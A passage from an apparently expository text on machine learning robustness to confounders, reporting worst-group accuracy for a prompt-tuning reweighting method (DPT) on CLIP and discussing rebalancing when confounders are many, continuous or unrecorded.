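where N is the number of images in the group and p is the average probability the model gives to the correct class. With η = 0, the method simply balances the groups. With η = 1, a group with p = 0.4 gets 1.65 times the total weight of one with p = 0.9. DPT also balances the classes and updates the weights throughout training.

The table gives accuracy on the worst group for the larger of two CLIP models, with average accuracy in brackets. MetaShift contains cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors:

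| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without tuning | 43.2% (84.0%) | 82.9% (85.8%) | 90.8% (96.2%) |
| Ordinary prompt tuning | 58.4% (90.8%) | 23.9% (94.4%) | 90.8% (96.6%) |
| DPT | 86.5% (90.2%) | 88.4% (89.7%) | 93.8% (96.0%) |
| GroupDRO with true labels | 87.4% (91.9%) | 88.9% (91.0%) | 92.8% (96.3%) |

On CelebA, ordinary prompt tuning lowered the worst group's accuracy by 59 points while raising the average, so a prompt can make a frozen model rely on the confounder. DPT nearly matches GroupDRO without true confounder labels. GroupDRO does far better here than in the BERT tests, which fits the earlier point about groups, because the groups here combine class and confounder.

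Although DPT does not subtract anything, it still needs someone to describe the confounder in words. That is easy for a background of water, but harder for a hospital whose notes differ in ways nobody has listed. Methods that need no description have to infer the groups from the model's behaviour. Jiang and colleagues tested one such method, which treats misclassified images as the minority group. It correctly identified only 16% of the worst group on Waterbirds, compared with 72% for CLIP using descriptions. This may help explain why JTT, which also relies on a model's mistakes, gained so little on text.

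### Several confounders, or unknown ones

Ding, Sheng and colleagues tested subtraction with one two-valued confounder. Rebalancing becomes harder with more confounders, because every combination of label and confounder values needs enough examples. A yes-or-no label gives four combinations with one two-valued confounder and sixteen with three. Tan and colleagues warn that with a confounder such as medication type, which can have hundreds of rare values, the rarest value limits how much data remains after rebalancing. They consider continuous confounders, such as pollution levels, an open problem.

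Subtraction would need only one vector per confounder, but each vector would need its own λ, and the vectors might interfere with each other, as the three trait vectors did in Llama 3.1.

Tan and colleagues point out that a shift in the confounder's link to the label can't be identified if nobody has recorded the confounder and nothing in the data stands in for it. They advise researchers to map out the factors that could influence both the texts and the labels before collecting data, while those factors can still be recorded.
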